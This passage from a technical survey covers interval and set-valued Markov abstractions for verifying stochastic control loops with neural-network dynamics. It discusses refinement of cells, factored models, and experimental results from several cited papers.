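Comparing two distributions from the same ambiguity set, one piece of noise at a time, gives a bound on the diameter of a set-valued model. Both distributions give the piece the same probability and place it somewhere in the same cluster, so no probability has to move further than the width of the cluster. If cells and pieces of noise have diameter at most h, and f changes by at most L times the change in its inputs, the reachable set has diameter at most 2Lh. The cells it touches can extend beyond it by h at each end, so the ambiguity diameter is at most 2(L + 1)h, which goes to 0 as h does. (Gracia and Lahijanian print a slightly smaller constant because they count the overhang only once, but the limit is the same.) The region outside the safe set doesn't shrink, but its value is 0 everywhere, and their paper proves that treating it as one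 state leaves the bounds unchanged.

When probability intervals are built from reachable sets, a piece of noise counts towards the lower end only if its set fits inside the target cell, but towards the upper end whenever its set touches the cell. With one state variable, additive noise, cells of width h and much finer pieces of noise, each reachable set is about Lh wide if f has slope L on the starting cell. The set touches the target for a range of noise values (1 + L)h long and fits inside it for a range (1 − L)h long, or never if L is 1 or more. The true probability corresponds to a range of length h.

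On a fine grid, the lower bound is thus (1 − L) times the true probability, or 0 if L ≥ 1, and the upper bound is (1 + L) times the true probability. These factors don't depend on h, so shrinking the cells further doesn't tighten the bounds. If the next state lands in the goal with probability 0.5 and L is 0.5, the bounds stay near 0.25 and 0.75. In cell 1 of the example, L is 1, so every lower bound is 0 on every grid.

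Gracia and Lahijanian's proof uses such a case. Pieces of noise with total probability 0.5 certainly lead to the goal in one step, but f stretches the cells, so each reachable set covers more than one cell. All the lower bounds are therefore 0. Each piece counts at least twice in the upper bounds for the goal's cells, so these sum to at least 1. The interval model thus allows success probabilities of both 0 and 1 on every uniform grid below a certain size.

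The theorem concerns only this one way of computing the intervals, although the paper's abstract states that interval abstractions in general lack a guarantee of convergence. According to the paper's introduction, interval models are asymptotically optimal when they use the tightest transition bounds, which is possible with additive Gaussian noise. By the scaling argument, intervals computed by integrating a Gaussian over a shrinking mean box converge.

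In the first of two experiments comparing the models, a controller had to bring a room's temperature to between 20.75 and 21.25 degrees within 20 steps while keeping it between 19 and 22. After eight rounds of refinement, the set-valued model had 1,280 states and 256 pieces of noise, and its gap was within 2%. Refinement did not narrow the interval model's gap.

The second experiment used a cart in the plane with eight possible headings. The cart had 60 steps to reach a charging station while avoiding obstacles, and if it drove through water it had to dry off on a carpet first. The strength of the disturbance varied with position and passed through a tanh function, so the Gaussian formula for additive noise did not apply. In a large part of the plane, the interval model's lower and upper bounds were practically 0 and 1 on both the coarse and the fine grid. The set-valued bounds were tighter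 and improved with refinement. Strictly speaking, the theorem excludes the cart's noise, which was Gaussian before the tanh and therefore unbounded.

### Measured gains and costs

In 2025 experiments, Gracia and Lahijanian compared the models on two vehicle tasks and a room-heating task, using the same reachable sets for all models. The gap in the table is the difference between the two bounds, averaged over all cells not yet in the goal or a failed state. The times are for computing the controller and its bounds.

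| System | States | Pieces of noise | Gap, interval | Gap, multi-interval | Gap, set-valued | Minutes, interval | Minutes, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 901 | 145 | 0.156 | 0.099 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 2,026 | 145 | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 3,601 | 145 | 0.064 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 5,626 | 145 | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 16.9 | 4.5 |
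| Vehicle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 37 | 0.885 | 0.740 | 0.558 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| Vehicle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 | timed out | 0.260 | 6.8 | 24.4 |
| Four rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 | 0.102 | 0.021 | 1.1 | 6.8 |

Increasing the smaller vehicle's interval model from 2,026 to 3,601 states did not improve it on average and more than tripled the run time. But the set-valued model's gap fell in every round. For the larger vehicle, dividing the noise more finely improved both models without adding states.

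Set-valued models also led to somewhat better controllers. With 101 pieces of noise, the larger vehicle reached its goal in 90.9% of simulated runs under the set-valued controller and in 88.0% under the interval one. For the same starting cells, the proven lower and upper bounds averaged 0.707 and 0.963 for the set-valued model, and 0.479 and 0.972 for the interval model. Both simulated rates are much closer to the upper bound, so most of the gap between the bounds comes from the lower bound being too low.

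The time and memory needed depend on how much the clusters overlap. One step of value iteration takes time proportional to the number of cells, actions and pieces of noise, multiplied by the size of the largest cluster. Clusters are small when there are few state variables. The set-valued model with 5,626 states needed 0.205 gigabytes, compared with 0.577 for the interval model, because it stores only one probability for each piece of noise, along with the lists of cells. With more variables, a reachable set touches more cells and the same cell appears in more clusters. For the four rooms, the set-valued model needed 0.544 gigabytes and the interval model 0.200.

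Multi-interval models were slow in every case. The four-room case took 110 minutes, and the larger vehicle case exceeded the six-hour limit with both 65 and 101 pieces of noise. All programs ran in MATLAB on a single processor thread. Fast software exists only for interval models, so a dedicated program could shorten the run times of set-valued models.

### Which model suits a neural control loop

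These comparisons don't show that a set-valued model beats intervals from the Gaussian formula, and with coarse cells it can do worse. Consider again the probability of moving from cell 1 to cell 1 or cell 3 in the example. For any value of the noise, the reachable set is 0.4 wide, the same as a cell, so it almost always overlaps two adjacent cells. At least one of them is neither cell 1 nor cell 3, and the adversary can always pick that one. The set-valued lower bound is therefore 0, compared with 0.244 from the Gaussian intervals and a true minimum of 0.315. With cells a quarter as wide, the set-valued bound from the leftmost cell is 0.218 and the Gaussian bound is 0.262, while the true minimum is the same.

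Like intervals built from reachable sets, the set-valued model lets the adversary use a different mean for each piece of noise. The Gaussian intervals let it change the mean only from one target cell to another. For the two-step safety bound, both models give the same value, 0.9919, because the leftmost mean is the adversary's best choice for every piece of noise.

For a network with additive Gaussian noise, the mean box and the error function remain a sensible default, and their bounds converge. A set-valued model is the better choice when noise enters inside the network or passes through a nonlinear plant, so that no formula for the landing probability exists. CROWN can still supply the reachable sets if the engineer adds the noise as an extra input to the computation graph and bounds f over each combination of a cell and a piece of noise. This requires one CROWN run per combination, so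 2,026 cells with 145 pieces of noise would need about 294,000 runs per action, compared with 2,026 when the noise is additive.

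## Splitting the cells that matter

Halving every cell along every axis eventually tightens the bounds, but with three state variables each round multiplies the number of cells by eight and the number of intervals by 64. Much of that work goes into cells whose bounds were already tight. Adams and colleagues instead split a few cells per round, chosen using the previous round's results.

### The refinement loop

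1. Build a coarse model and compute the lower and upper bound for every cell.
2. Stop if the bounds are tight enough.
3. Give each cell a score that estimates how much uncertainty it causes.
4. Cut a fixed number of the highest-scoring cells in two, each along one axis.
5. Compute the new intervals, run the model checker again and return to step 2.

The cuts run parallel to the axes of the whitened coordinates, so the pieces are still boxes and the formulas for the transition intervals still apply.

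After splitting a cell, a program can keep most of the old model. The other cells' mean boxes don't change, so each split requires only two new runs of the network verifier per action. If the model had m cells, each half needs a new row of m + 2 intervals. Each of the other m − 1 rows needs two new intervals, for transitions into the halves. That makes 4m + 2 new intervals per action, or about 60,000 for a model with 15,000 cells, compared with about 225 million for a complete rebuild. Value iteration has to run on the whole model again, because a better bound in one cell can improve the bounds in every cell that leads to it.

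### Scoring the cells

The score that Adams and colleagues use is the cell's probability gap multiplied by the total width of the intervals leading into it:

score(q) = [up(q) − low(q)] × Σ over a and q′ of [P(q′, a, q) − p(q′, a, q)]

where P and p are the upper and lower ends of the interval for moving from q′ to q under action a. (Both versions of the paper print the gap as the lower bound minus the upper. Scores would then never be positive, and the loop would split the most certain cells first.)

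The second factor measures how much the adversary can change the probability of reaching the cell q. If that probability is known exactly, a poor lower bound in q has little effect on the bounds in other cells.

For ten-step safety in the example, the scores are:

| Cell | Probability gap | Total width of intervals into the cell | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00908 | 0.301 | 0.00273 |
| 2 | 0.00022 | 0.525 | 0.00012 |
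| 3 | 0.00017 | 0.616 | 0.00010 |
| 4 | 0.00017 | 0.157 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.00017 | 0.001 | < 0.00001 |

Cell 1 correctly ranks first, with a score more than 20 times as high as any other cell's, but the rest of the ranking is less convincing. Cell 3 scores almost as high as cell 2, although cell 3's outgoing intervals are already exact and splitting it would not change any bound. The score is based on the intervals into a cell, whereas a split mainly tightens the intervals out of it. Multiplying the score by the total width of the outgoing intervals would give cells 3, 4 and 5 a score of zero.

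The score can also be too low for a cell that the loop rarely enters. Suppose a fault in the controller raised the gap in cell 5 to 1 without changing the transition intervals into that cell. The cell's score would be 0.0014, still only half that of cell 1, although a state starting in cell 5 would have no guarantee. With several actions, the score is further distorted because the sum includes actions that the computed strategy never uses.

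### Splitting cell 1

Cutting cell 1 at −0.8 divides its mean box, [−0.5, −0.1], into [−0.5, −0.3] for the left half and [−0.3, −0.1] for the right half. The total width of the outgoing intervals falls from 1.31 for the whole cell to 0.54 for the left half and 0.77 for the right half.

The one-step safety bound for the right half rises from 0.9938 to 0.9998, because the worst starting point is now −0.8 instead of −1. The bound for the left half stays at 0.9938, since that half still contains −1. Over ten steps, every cell benefits:

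| Cell | Lower bound before the split | Lower bound after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, left half | 0.9909 | 0.9933 |
| Cell 1, right half | 0.9909 | 0.9997 |
| Cell 2 | 0.99977 | 0.99997 |
| Cells 3, 4 and 5 | 0.99983 | 0.99998 |

Splitting cell 1 doesn't change the means that cells 2 to 5 can produce. The bounds for those cells improve because a state that drifts into the old cell 1 usually lands in its right half, and the adversary can no longer treat that state as if it were at −1.

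In the next round, the left half scores 0.00039 and the right half 0.00007, so the loop cuts the left half again. Its gap is about 0.0065, and about 0.006 of that is the real difference in safety between −1 and −0.8. Further cuts therefore concentrate near −1, where the safety probability changes fastest.

Suppose the target is a gap of at most 0.001 for one-step safety. Halving only the cells that miss this target takes nine splits and ends with 14 cells. The smallest are 0.00625 wide, and a uniform grid of that width would have 320 cells.

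### Choosing the axis

With more than one state variable, the program must also choose which axis to split the cell along. Adams and colleagues want the split that most reduces the volume of the hull around the possible means. Instead of computing that volume, they measure how much the linear bounds stretch each edge of the cell and split along the axis of the most stretched edge.

The preprint by Adams and colleagues gives the calculation. Let A be the slope matrix of the lower or upper linear function. An edge of length d along axis l becomes a vector whose length is d times the length of column l of A. Dividing by d leaves the length of the column, so the rule picks the axis with the longest column, over both linear functions and all actions. (The printed formula uses two opposite corners of the cell for every edge and then selects the coordinate in which an edge's ends agree. The description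 in the text makes clear that it should use the ends of each edge and the coordinate in which they differ.)

Because the rule divides by the edge's length, it can keep cutting an axis that no longer contributes the most uncertainty. For example, if f(x) = (0.5x₁, 2x₂) on a square cell with sides of length 1, the stretches are 0.5 and 2, so the program cuts the second axis. After two such cuts, each piece has an image of 0.5 by 0.5, and the two axes contribute equally to the uncertainty. But the stretches are still 0.5 and 2, so the program goes on cutting the second axis forever and the first side never shrinks. The slopes of a network's linear bounds change from cell to cell, so the program may not get stuck like this, but the rule doesn't prevent it.

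Multiplying the stretch by the edge length solves the problem. In this example, the program would then alternate between the axes after the first two cuts. Li and colleagues prefer a rule based on the same idea for splitting a verifier's input box.

### Scores from paths and from the kernel

Adams and colleagues note that their score closely resembles one that Dutreix and Coogan proposed in 2018 for verifying mixed monotone systems. In their 2019 paper, Dutreix and Coogan instead compare the best-case and worst-case behaviour of the interval chain along whole paths that satisfy the specification, and refine the partition where the two differ. This takes more computation than multiplying two numbers per cell, but it accounts for how an undecided starting state reaches the cell to be split, while the score of Adams and colleagues accounts for only the last transition into that cell.

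An earlier method can choose which cells to split without the model checker's results. *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and Verification of Stochastic Processes* (Soudjani and Abate, 2013) builds an ordinary Markov chain with a separate error bound. The bound depends on the size of each cell and on how quickly the transition kernel changes within it, so the program can refine the cells with the largest local error before it computes any safety probability.

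The drawback is that the kernel may change quickly in places that hardly affect the result. In the example, f has slope 1 in cell 1 and in part of cell 2, so a measure of this kind would rate the two cells about equally, but for ten-step safety the gap in cell 1 is about 40 times as large as the gap in cell 2. However, a grid that depends only on the kernel can serve several specifications, whereas a grid refined for one specification may be too coarse for another.

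### The 2022 case studies

Adams and colleagues tested the loop on three systems, each with several controllers to switch between. They ran the tests on a laptop processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

| System | Hidden layers | Noise covariance as printed (diagonal) | Controllers | Time | Final number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables | 3 of 20 neurons | 0.2, 0.2 | 4 | 65 seconds | 1,500 |
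| Car, three variables | 4 of 50 neurons | 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 | 7 | 36 minutes | About 10,000 or 2,000 |
| Five variables | 5 of 100 neurons | 0.05 on each axis | 3 | 2 hours | About 15,000 |

The noise levels and the sizes of the two smaller networks come from a settings table found only in the preprint. That table lists the two-variable system as experiment 1 and the car as experiment 2, but the text reverses them. The table also gives each of the three systems a different task from the one in the text. Each row above uses the entry with the same number of state variables. The published text confirms the car's seven controllers and the size of the largest network.

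The printed noise is also hard to reconcile with the results for five variables, so the table probably gives standard deviations rather than variances. A variance of 0.05 means a standard deviation of 0.224, and on three of the axes the safe set runs only from −0.4 to 0.4. Even if the next state's mean were at the centre, the state would stay inside on all three axes with probability only 0.795. No state outside the goal could then succeed with a higher probability, yet the paper reports near-certain success from a large part of the domain.

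The car had to overtake an obstacle and reach a goal region. The final grid was fine around the corners of the obstacle and kept its initial coarse cells where the outcome was clear. According to the preprint, the model had roughly a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid of its smallest cells. That means about 1/25 as many intervals. The same sentence in the preprint gives a figure of 10,000, but it is unclear whether this refers to the refined model or the uniform grid, so the table gives two numbers. The published version omits the sentence.

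This is encouraging but does not show how good the score is. A uniform grid might have reached similar bounds with larger cells, and the paper does not compare its score with simpler choices, such as splitting the cells with the largest gap.

The car also shows a complication that arises when the program chooses the controller. Adams and colleagues labelled a cell "yes" if its lower bound was at least 0.95, "no" if its upper bound was below 0.95, and undecided otherwise. During refinement, some "no" cells became "yes". This could not happen with a fixed controller, because a correct upper bound below 0.95 rules out a later "yes". But these upper bounds applied only to the current strategy. On a coarse grid, the lower bound may be close to 0 for every action, so the program has little to base its choice on and may pick a bad action. It then finds a better one on a finer grid.

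A program that stopped examining "no" cells would therefore miss some good strategies. The score can cause the same mistake, because a strategy that certainly fails has a gap of zero and so a score of zero. Computing the upper bound over all strategies avoids this, because the gap then stays above zero while a better strategy might still exist.

### Splitting a cell or tightening its bound

Unlike splitting a cell, tightening the network bound inside it adds no states, so when a row has wide intervals, it helps to check first which of the two is needed. In the example, cell 1 must be split because its mean box is already exact, while cell 2 with α = 0 needs only a better slope.

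The engineer can use a few hundred samples of f to choose which remedy to try. If the sampled values nearly fill the mean box, the cell needs splitting. If they occupy a small part of it, the network bound probably needs tightening. The samples only guide this choice, so they don't affect the soundness of the final bounds.

ten Voorde (2024), in *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions*, made such a comparison. His system had four state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. He used the software of Adams and colleagues on a uniform grid of 25,600 cells, with an optimised version of CROWN for the network bounds. For one cell, he plotted 512 sampled next states against the computed box. The box fitted closely for the two velocities but was loose for the cart's position and the pendulum's angle.

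He then examined a slice of the state space with low velocities. The task was to reach a desired region within 20 steps without leaving the modelled region. In simulation, the loop succeeded almost every time from a large part of the slice, but the model could not guarantee a success probability of 0.95 for any cell in the slice.

Trying tighter network bounds would have added little computing time. In a second experiment with three controllers, computing the boxes took 382 seconds and computing the transition intervals took about 4,200. Tripling the time spent on the boxes would have added 17% to the total, whereas doubling the number of cells would have roughly quadrupled the number of intervals.

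But even exact network bounds would probably not have been enough. Each cell was 0.0625 metres wide in position and 0.45 metres per second wide in velocity. In one step of 0.1 seconds, that range of velocities spreads the position by another 0.045 metres, so the true range of the next position is about 0.11 metres wide and always crosses a cell edge. The cells were also between 27 and 69 noise standard deviations wide, so the adversary can send nearly all the probability to either side of an edge. Cells two standard deviations wide, as in the running example, would require cutting each of the 25,600 cells into more than 200,000 pieces.

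### When to stop

Every round produces valid bounds, so refinement can stop after any round. Adams and colleagues fix the number of cells to split per round but give no rule for when to stop.

The strictest common rule is to keep splitting until the gap in every cell is at most some ε. Gracia and Lahijanian's 2026 algorithm uses this rule with upper bounds that cover all strategies, so the final controller is within ε of the best possible one from every starting state.

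Their proof that this loop ends under vanishing ambiguity allows each new partition to depend on the last round's results, but it requires the largest cell to shrink towards zero. A program that splits only high-scoring cells may never split some of the others, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a program will end. A simple safeguard is to also split the largest cells every few rounds.

If the task is to prove a required probability, splitting can often stop much earlier. The example's original five cells are already enough to prove ten-step safety from every state with probability at least 0.99, so no split is necessary.

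Splitting may never turn every cell into a "yes" or "no". Suppose the example requires a one-step safety probability of 0.995. The true probability equals 0.995 at about x = −0.985 and is lower to the left and higher to the right, so the cell around that point remains undecided however small it becomes. A practical rule is to stop when the undecided cells make up less than a chosen fraction of the safe set.

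Splitting does not reduce some gaps, such as those from reachable-set intervals or from cells on a controller's decision boundary. Gracia and Lahijanian proved this for reachable-set intervals only on uniform grids, but they expect it to hold on non-uniform grids too. The score stays high in cells with these gaps, so the refinement loop keeps splitting them without improving them. A program can detect this by recording how much each split reduces the gap. If several splits in the same place barely reduce it, the engineer needs a different model there, such as a set-valued one or separate rows for each action.

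## Growth with the number of state variables

Refinement reduces the number of cells, but the count still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with n state variables and N cells per axis has Nⁿ cells. An interval model with |S| states and |A| actions stores two probability bounds for each pair of states and each action, or 2|S|²|A| numbers in all. Each additional variable multiplies the number of states by N and the number of intervals by N².

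### Counting the cost

Eight cells per axis and six variables give 8⁶ = 262,144 cells. One action then requires about 137 billion numbers (2 × 262,144²), which take up 1.1 terabytes at eight bytes each. A seventh variable raises this to 70 terabytes.

Keeping eight cells per axis may not be enough, because the interval widths of the separate axes add up. If all axes behave alike, going from two variables to six would also require cells a third as wide to keep the same guaranteed gap.

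Bounding the network takes much less computation than computing the transition intervals, because CROWN runs once per cell and action, while each action needs an interval for every pair of cells. With 192,000 cells and two actions, the neural cart-pole that Mathiesen and colleagues studied needs 384,000 CROWN runs and 74 billion intervals. Doubling the number of cells on each of the four axes would multiply the runs by 16 and the intervals by 256.

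### Sparse storage, parallel hardware and recomputation

Most next states are out of reach in one step, so a program can store only the transitions whose upper bound is above a threshold. *AMYTISS* (2020), a tool that builds ordinary Markov decision processes in parallel, uses such a threshold to save memory when the noise is Gaussian. In an interval model, dropping the small entries without compensating for them would be unsound. The program can keep the lower bound on the probability of success valid by adding the dropped upper bounds to the upper bound of the transition to the outside state. In the running example, doing this for the jump from cell 1 to cell 5 lowers the one-step safety bound for cell 1 only from 0.9938 to 0.9936. To keep the upper bound on the probability of success valid, the program has to add the dropped probability to a state that counts as success.

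Sparsity saves less memory when noise can move the state to several cells along every axis. If the state can reach six of the eight cells on each of six axes, it can reach 6⁶ of the 8⁶ cells, or 18%. The 1.1 terabytes then shrink only to about 200 gigabytes, plus the indices that record which entries are present.

Parallel hardware shortens the calculation. The sorting step hands out the remaining probability in order, and each state's share depends only on the total interval width ahead of it. A graphics processor can therefore compute these running totals in parallel and then assign all the shares at once. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) tested this in *IntervalMDP.jl* on 35 models with up to tens of millions of transitions. For the largest model, 200 steps of value iteration took 30 seconds on a graphics processor, 372 seconds on an ordinary processor and 1,235 seconds in PRISM.

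Graphics processors usually have less memory than the main computer, so the paper recommends sparse storage for them. The card in this test had 6 gigabytes, enough for a dense model with one action and about 19,000 states. A hundred times as much memory would hold ten times as many states, but with six state variables that allows only 1.5 times as many cells per axis. Memory use also grows with the number of actions. *IMPaCT* (2024) reports 92.6 gigabytes for the transition matrix of a vehicle with three state variables, 15,435 states and 99 inputs.

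Another option is to store only the mean boxes and recompute the intervals at each step of value iteration. For six variables with eight cells per axis, the boxes take up 25 megabytes per action, but the program must compute 69 billion intervals per step. At a billion intervals per second, each step takes about 70 seconds, and with seven variables it takes 73 minutes.

### Storing each axis separately

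In 2025, Mathiesen and colleagues introduced the orthogonally decoupled IMDP, a finite model that stores the intervals for each axis separately and never multiplies them together. Later work uses the term factored IMDP.

Divide each axis into N slices, so that a cell is a combination of one slice per axis. For each starting cell and action, the model stores an interval for the probability of landing in each slice of each axis. Its ambiguity set, the product set, contains every distribution that results from choosing one distribution per axis within these intervals and multiplying them. The model stores

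2 · |S| · |A| · n · |S|^(1/n)

numbers, where |S|^(1/n) is simply N. This is fewer than for all pairs by a factor of Nⁿ⁻¹/n. With eight slices per axis and one action, the storage is:

| State variables | Cells | Intervals for all pairs | Intervals per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 | 268 megabytes | 2.1 megabytes |
| 5 | 32,768 | 17 gigabytes | 21 megabytes |
| 6 | 262,144 | 1.1 terabytes | 201 megabytes |
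| 7 | 2,097,152 | 70 terabytes | 1.9 gigabytes |
| 8 | 16.8 million | 4.5 petabytes | 17 gigabytes |

These counts leave out the extra outside state on each axis. The last column still grows exponentially, but each new variable multiplies storage by about 9 instead of 64.

### Why the product set is smaller

Multiplying the intervals of the separate axes gives an ordinary interval model but loses information. In the two-by-two example of Mathiesen and colleagues, each axis has two slices. The first slice has probability at most 0.5 on the vertical axis and at most 0.8 on the horizontal axis, so the cell where they meet has probability at most 0.4. The distribution 0.4, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.22 over the four cells respects all the multiplied intervals, but it is not the product of any two axis distributions.

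No product of two distributions gives these numbers. A probability of 0.4 for the first cell requires exactly 0.5 and 0.8 on the two axes, which leaves 0.5 and 0.2 for the other slices. The cell combining those slices must then have probability 0.1, not 0.22.

Mathiesen and colleagues prove that the product set always lies inside the set defined by the multiplied intervals. They also assign values to the four cells and compute one step of robust value iteration. The lower bound on the expected value is 2.16 with separate axes and 2.06 with multiplied intervals.

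*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) gives a similar example in which the impossible distribution is a corner of the larger set. Such distributions do the most harm, because the adversary's best choice for a linear objective is always at a corner.

The loss grows with the number of variables. Suppose several copies of the example's loop run side by side with independent noise, each starting in cell 1. The first copy moves to cell 2 with probability at least 0.302, whatever the others do, and the product set preserves this bound. With multiplied intervals, the adversary can assign every joint outcome in which the first copy reaches cell 2 its minimum probability. The lower bounds on the transition probabilities from cell 1 add up to 0.3753, so each additional copy multiplies the 0.302 bound by this factor. The bound falls to 0.113 with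 two copies and 0.002 with six.

### Value iteration one axis at a time

The product set is generally not convex, and the adversary's objective is now a sum of products of unknown probabilities. The ordinary sorting step cannot minimise it. Mathiesen and colleagues solve an easier problem, which for two axes has two stages:

1. For each slice of the first axis, run the sorting step over the second axis to find the lowest expected value given that slice.
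2. Run the sorting step over the first axis, using the results of stage 1 as the values of its slices.

With more axes, the program starts at the last one and works backwards.

The result is a valid lower bound but not always the exact minimum, because the adversary may pick a different distribution on the second axis for each slice of the first. Suppose each axis has slices A and B, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the run succeeds if both axes land on the same letter. If the first axis lands on A, the adversary gives A a probability of only 0.4 on the second axis, and if it lands on B, it does the same with B. The computed probability of success is therefore 0.40. A true product requires one choice for both cases, and the exact minimum is 0.48:

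| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Multiplied intervals | 0.32 |
| One axis at a time | 0.40 |
| McCormick relaxation | 0.48 |
| All products of corners | 0.48 |

The last two methods come from Schnitzer and colleagues. They prove that the exact minimum lies at a product of corners of the separate ambiguity sets, so the first method finds it by trying every combination of corners. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of slices, so the second method replaces each product of probabilities with a new variable and constrains it by McCormick envelopes, the same linear bounds that handle products in nonlinear plants. This gives a linear programme that is exact here but not in general. On a full grid, it would need at least one variable for each possible next cell, or 262,144 for six state variables with eight slices each, and it would have to be solved for every starting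 cell at every step. Sorting one axis at a time takes much less computation.

Reducing storage does not speed up value iteration by the same factor, because each starting cell still requires combining the values of all |S| next cells. Mathiesen and colleagues give a time complexity of O(|S|² |A| log |S|^(1/n)), which improves on that of an ordinary IMDP only in the logarithm.

### Independent noise and a regular grid

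The product form requires the probability of landing in a cell to be a product over the axes, as it is when the noise components are independent. Correlated noise violates this requirement, and widening the intervals doesn't help, because every distribution in the set is still a product. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that no product set is sound unless the transition kernel is a product on the given grid.

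Whitening can remove correlation from Gaussian noise. The procedure that sorts one axis at a time could also handle some correlation directly. It already lets the distribution along the second axis depend on the slice of the first, so it would remain sound if the second axis's intervals covered the conditional probabilities for every slice. Strong correlation would make these intervals wide. Mathiesen and colleagues leave dependent noise to future work.

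The cells must also form a regular grid. Slices may differ in width, but every cut must run through the whole safe set. With six variables and eight slices per axis, one new cut adds 32,768 cells, whereas splitting a single cell adds one. The product form therefore can't limit the number of cells by refining only those that matter.

### Results up to seven variables

Mathiesen and colleagues compared their model with the multiplied intervals of Adams and colleagues on the same grids. All tasks below had a horizon of ten steps, and the programs ran on 12 processor cores with 200 gigabytes of memory. The lower bounds are averages over cells.

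| System | Variables | Cells | Lower bound, multiplied | Lower bound, product | Seconds to build, product | Seconds to check, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, reach-avoid | 2 | 1,600 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 14 | 8 |
| Car parking | 2 | 1,600 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Car learned from data | 3 | 25,600 | 0.216 | 0.362 | 14 | 20 |
| Building heating | 4 | 1,225 | 0.090 | 0.263 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
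| Neural cart-pole | 4 | 192,000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 236 | 551 |
| Linear system | 6 | 262,144 | out of memory | 0.958 | 9 | 360 |
| Linear system | 7 | 2,097,152 | over 24 hours | 0.952 | 66 | 13,904 |

The product form's lower bound was no worse than that of the multiplied intervals in any cell. IMPaCT did slightly better on one two-variable robot task, averaging 0.890 compared with 0.889.

The six-variable model used 237 megabytes of memory and the seven-variable model 2.3 gigabytes, so checking time replaced memory as the main obstacle. Checking took 39 times as long with seven variables as with six, and at that rate it would take more than six days with eight.

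The linear systems are unusually easy to keep safe. The mean of each variable's next value is 0.7 times its current value minus 0.1 times that of a neighbour, so from anywhere in the safe set, [−1, 1] on every axis, the next mean is between −0.8 and 0.8. The paper gives the noise covariance as 0.1 times the identity matrix, but 0.1 must be the standard deviation. With a variance of 0.1, the six-variable system would stay safe for ten steps with a probability of only 0.91 even if the mean returned to the centre at every step, and the reported lower bound is higher than that.

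A coarse grid is enough with a standard deviation of 0.1, because the next mean is always at least two standard deviations inside the boundary and a cell is only 2.5 standard deviations wide. Some cells still have bounds well below the average. In the six-variable system, the loop can leave the safe set in one step with probability 0.13 from certain corners, so the lower bounds there cannot exceed 0.87.

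### The neural cart-pole

The cart-pole is the only system in this comparison whose model is a feedforward network. The network has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and predicts the next position, velocity, pole angle and angular velocity. Its six inputs are the four state variables and two numbers that encode a push to the left or right. Value iteration chooses the push, so there is no neural controller.

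The program bounded the network with CROWN for each cell and push. The product-form model took 236 seconds to build, while the model with multiplied intervals took 42,326 seconds, or almost 12 hours. If both times include the CROWN runs, those runs took less than 1% of the longer time, and nearly all the rest went into computing intervals for pairs of cells.

The memory saving was smaller, from 1,591 to 611 megabytes. Sparse storage had already made the ordinary model fit, whereas a dense table for all pairs would take 1.2 terabytes. Checking took longer with the product form, 551 seconds instead of 3.75, because checking the ordinary model involves only its stored transitions. Counting both stages, the product form was still about 54 times as fast.

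The average lower bound on ten-step safety was 0.004, so the model guaranteed almost nothing for most cells. In the best case, its lower bound exceeded that of the ordinary model by 0.41. (Here too, 0.1 must be the standard deviation of the noise and not its variance, since otherwise no cell could have a safety probability above 0.13.)

Much of the result follows from the choice of state space. The state space covers angles from −0.42 to 0.42 radians and angular velocities from −34.028235 to 34.028235 radians per second. The cart's velocity has the same numerical limits. These velocity limits have the same digits as the largest single-precision number, 3.4028235 × 10³⁸, so they probably come from a software default rather than the task.

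In the common software version of this benchmark, a step lasts 0.02 seconds. If the network was trained on that version, a pole turning at 10 radians per second swings about 2 radians in ten steps, more than twice the width of the safe range, and the pushes are too weak to stop it. Fourteen of the 20 angular velocity slices lie entirely above that speed, so the true safety probability would be close to 0 in at least 70% of the cells, and its average couldn't be much above 0.3. An average lower bound near 0 would therefore be partly correct.

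The upper bounds are a clearer sign of looseness. The average gap was 0.76, so the average upper bound was about 0.77, far above 0.3. (The ordinary model's average gap was slightly smaller, 0.72, but each upper bound applies to the strategy that its own model selected, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.)

The cells are also too wide where accuracy matters most. A slice of angular velocity is 3.4 radians per second wide, or 34 standard deviations of the noise. A pole at rest lies on the edge of a slice, so the adversary may treat it as turning at 3.4 radians per second. At that speed, the angle changes by 0.68 radians in ten steps of 0.02 seconds, more than the 0.42 radians from upright to the limit. The product form cannot correct this, because it removes impossible combinations across axes but leaves the variation within a cell. The wide slices also help explain why the ordinary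 model was so sparse, since noise rarely moves the velocity across more than one edge.

The obvious next experiment would limit both velocities to between −3.4 and 3.4 and keep the 20 slices, making each slice a tenth as wide without adding any cells. CROWN's bounds would also tighten, and the lower bound would remain valid for the original task. The current experiment shows that building a four-variable neural model takes much less computation with the product form, but it does not show that the product form can certify such a model.

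### Factored models from data

Nazeri and colleagues build product-form models for systems whose dynamics and noise distribution are both unknown. They assume independent noise on each axis and a known limit on how fast each coordinate of the next state can change with the present state and input. From recorded transitions, the program computes the intervals in four steps:

1. For each cell and action, collect the transitions that start there.
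2. Enlarge each observed next state into a box that contains the next state from every point of the cell under the same noise.
3. On each axis, count the boxes that lie inside each slice and those that touch it.
4. Turn the two counts into a lower and an upper bound on the probability, using Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for estimating a probability from counts.

Treating each axis separately helps in two ways. A box fits inside a slice more often than inside a whole cell, because fitting inside a cell requires fitting on every axis. There are also fewer intervals to estimate, so each can use a larger share of the allowed failure probability. This second effect is modest because the number of samples depends only on the logarithm of that share. In the four-variable experiment, the formula gives about 27% fewer samples for the same interval width.

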